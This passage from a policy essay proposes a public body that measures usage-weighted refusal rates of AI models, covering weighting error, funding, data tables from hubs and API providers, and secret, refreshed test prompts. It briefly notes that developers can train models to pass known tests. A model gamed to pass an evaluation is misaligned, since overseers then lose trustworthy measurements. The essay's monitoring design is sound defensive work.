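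**Trade secrets.** Exact usage figures could show competitors which products are succeeding. However, a survey can tolerate imprecise weights. If each weight has an independent random error of 20%, refusal rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the effective number of models is 36, the error this adds to the population's rate is about

$$\frac{0.20 \times 30}{\sqrt{36}} = 1 \text{ percentage point}.$$

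Companies could therefore publish approximate figures a few months late. They could instead give the public body exact figures in confidence, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

Kireyev's automated labels cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. At that price, labelling 400 answers from each of 1,000 models would cost around $120. Running the models, paying people to check the labels and employing statisticians would cost far more. Public funding is safer than leaving companies to fund their own monitoring, which Stein and colleagues say can be of low quality without the right incentives.

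Developers who know the test can train their models to pass it. The monitoring body should buy API access through ordinary accounts, as well as keeping its prompts secret, refreshing them and testing harmless requests too. It should also measure refusals itself, because a company that has to report misuse has a reason to detect less of it.

A report that open-weight models refuse less could lead politicians to demand that models be removed or registered. Publishers might then move to smaller hubs or stop naming the models they started from, which would also make the survey less accurate. The monitoring body can reduce this risk by requesting data only from large hubs and API providers, placing no duties on individual publishers, and reporting averages without naming small developers. But it can't control how governments use its findings. This objection to monitoring is the hardest to answer,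 and it is a good reason to keep the body separate from any agency that can order removals.

### The smallest useful release

A monitoring body that ran its own tests would need only two monthly tables. Hubs would provide one row per model:

- the model's identifier and a hash of its files
- its recorded parents
- the dates it was uploaded and, if applicable, removed
- the approximate number of distinct users who downloaded it that month

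API providers would report one row per model version, with approximate numbers of users and conversations and the dates of any configuration changes. Routers would report the same counts for the traffic they handle, marked so that the surveyor doesn't count it twice. Every company would also have to say when it changed its counting rules.

These tables contain no prompts, customer names or prices. With them and its own test results, the body could calculate usage-weighted refusal rates and separate shifts in use from changes in behaviour. For models with recorded parents, the surveyor could also use them to estimate selection and copying changes on the hub.

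To estimate how many harmful requests models refuse in practice, a surveyor would need one more count from API providers, the number of conversations with each model version that open with a harmful request. Providers would all need to use the same classifier to identify these conversations, and an independent auditor would need to check a small random sample inside each company's systems. For models on private hardware, the surveyor would still have only download counts and user surveys.
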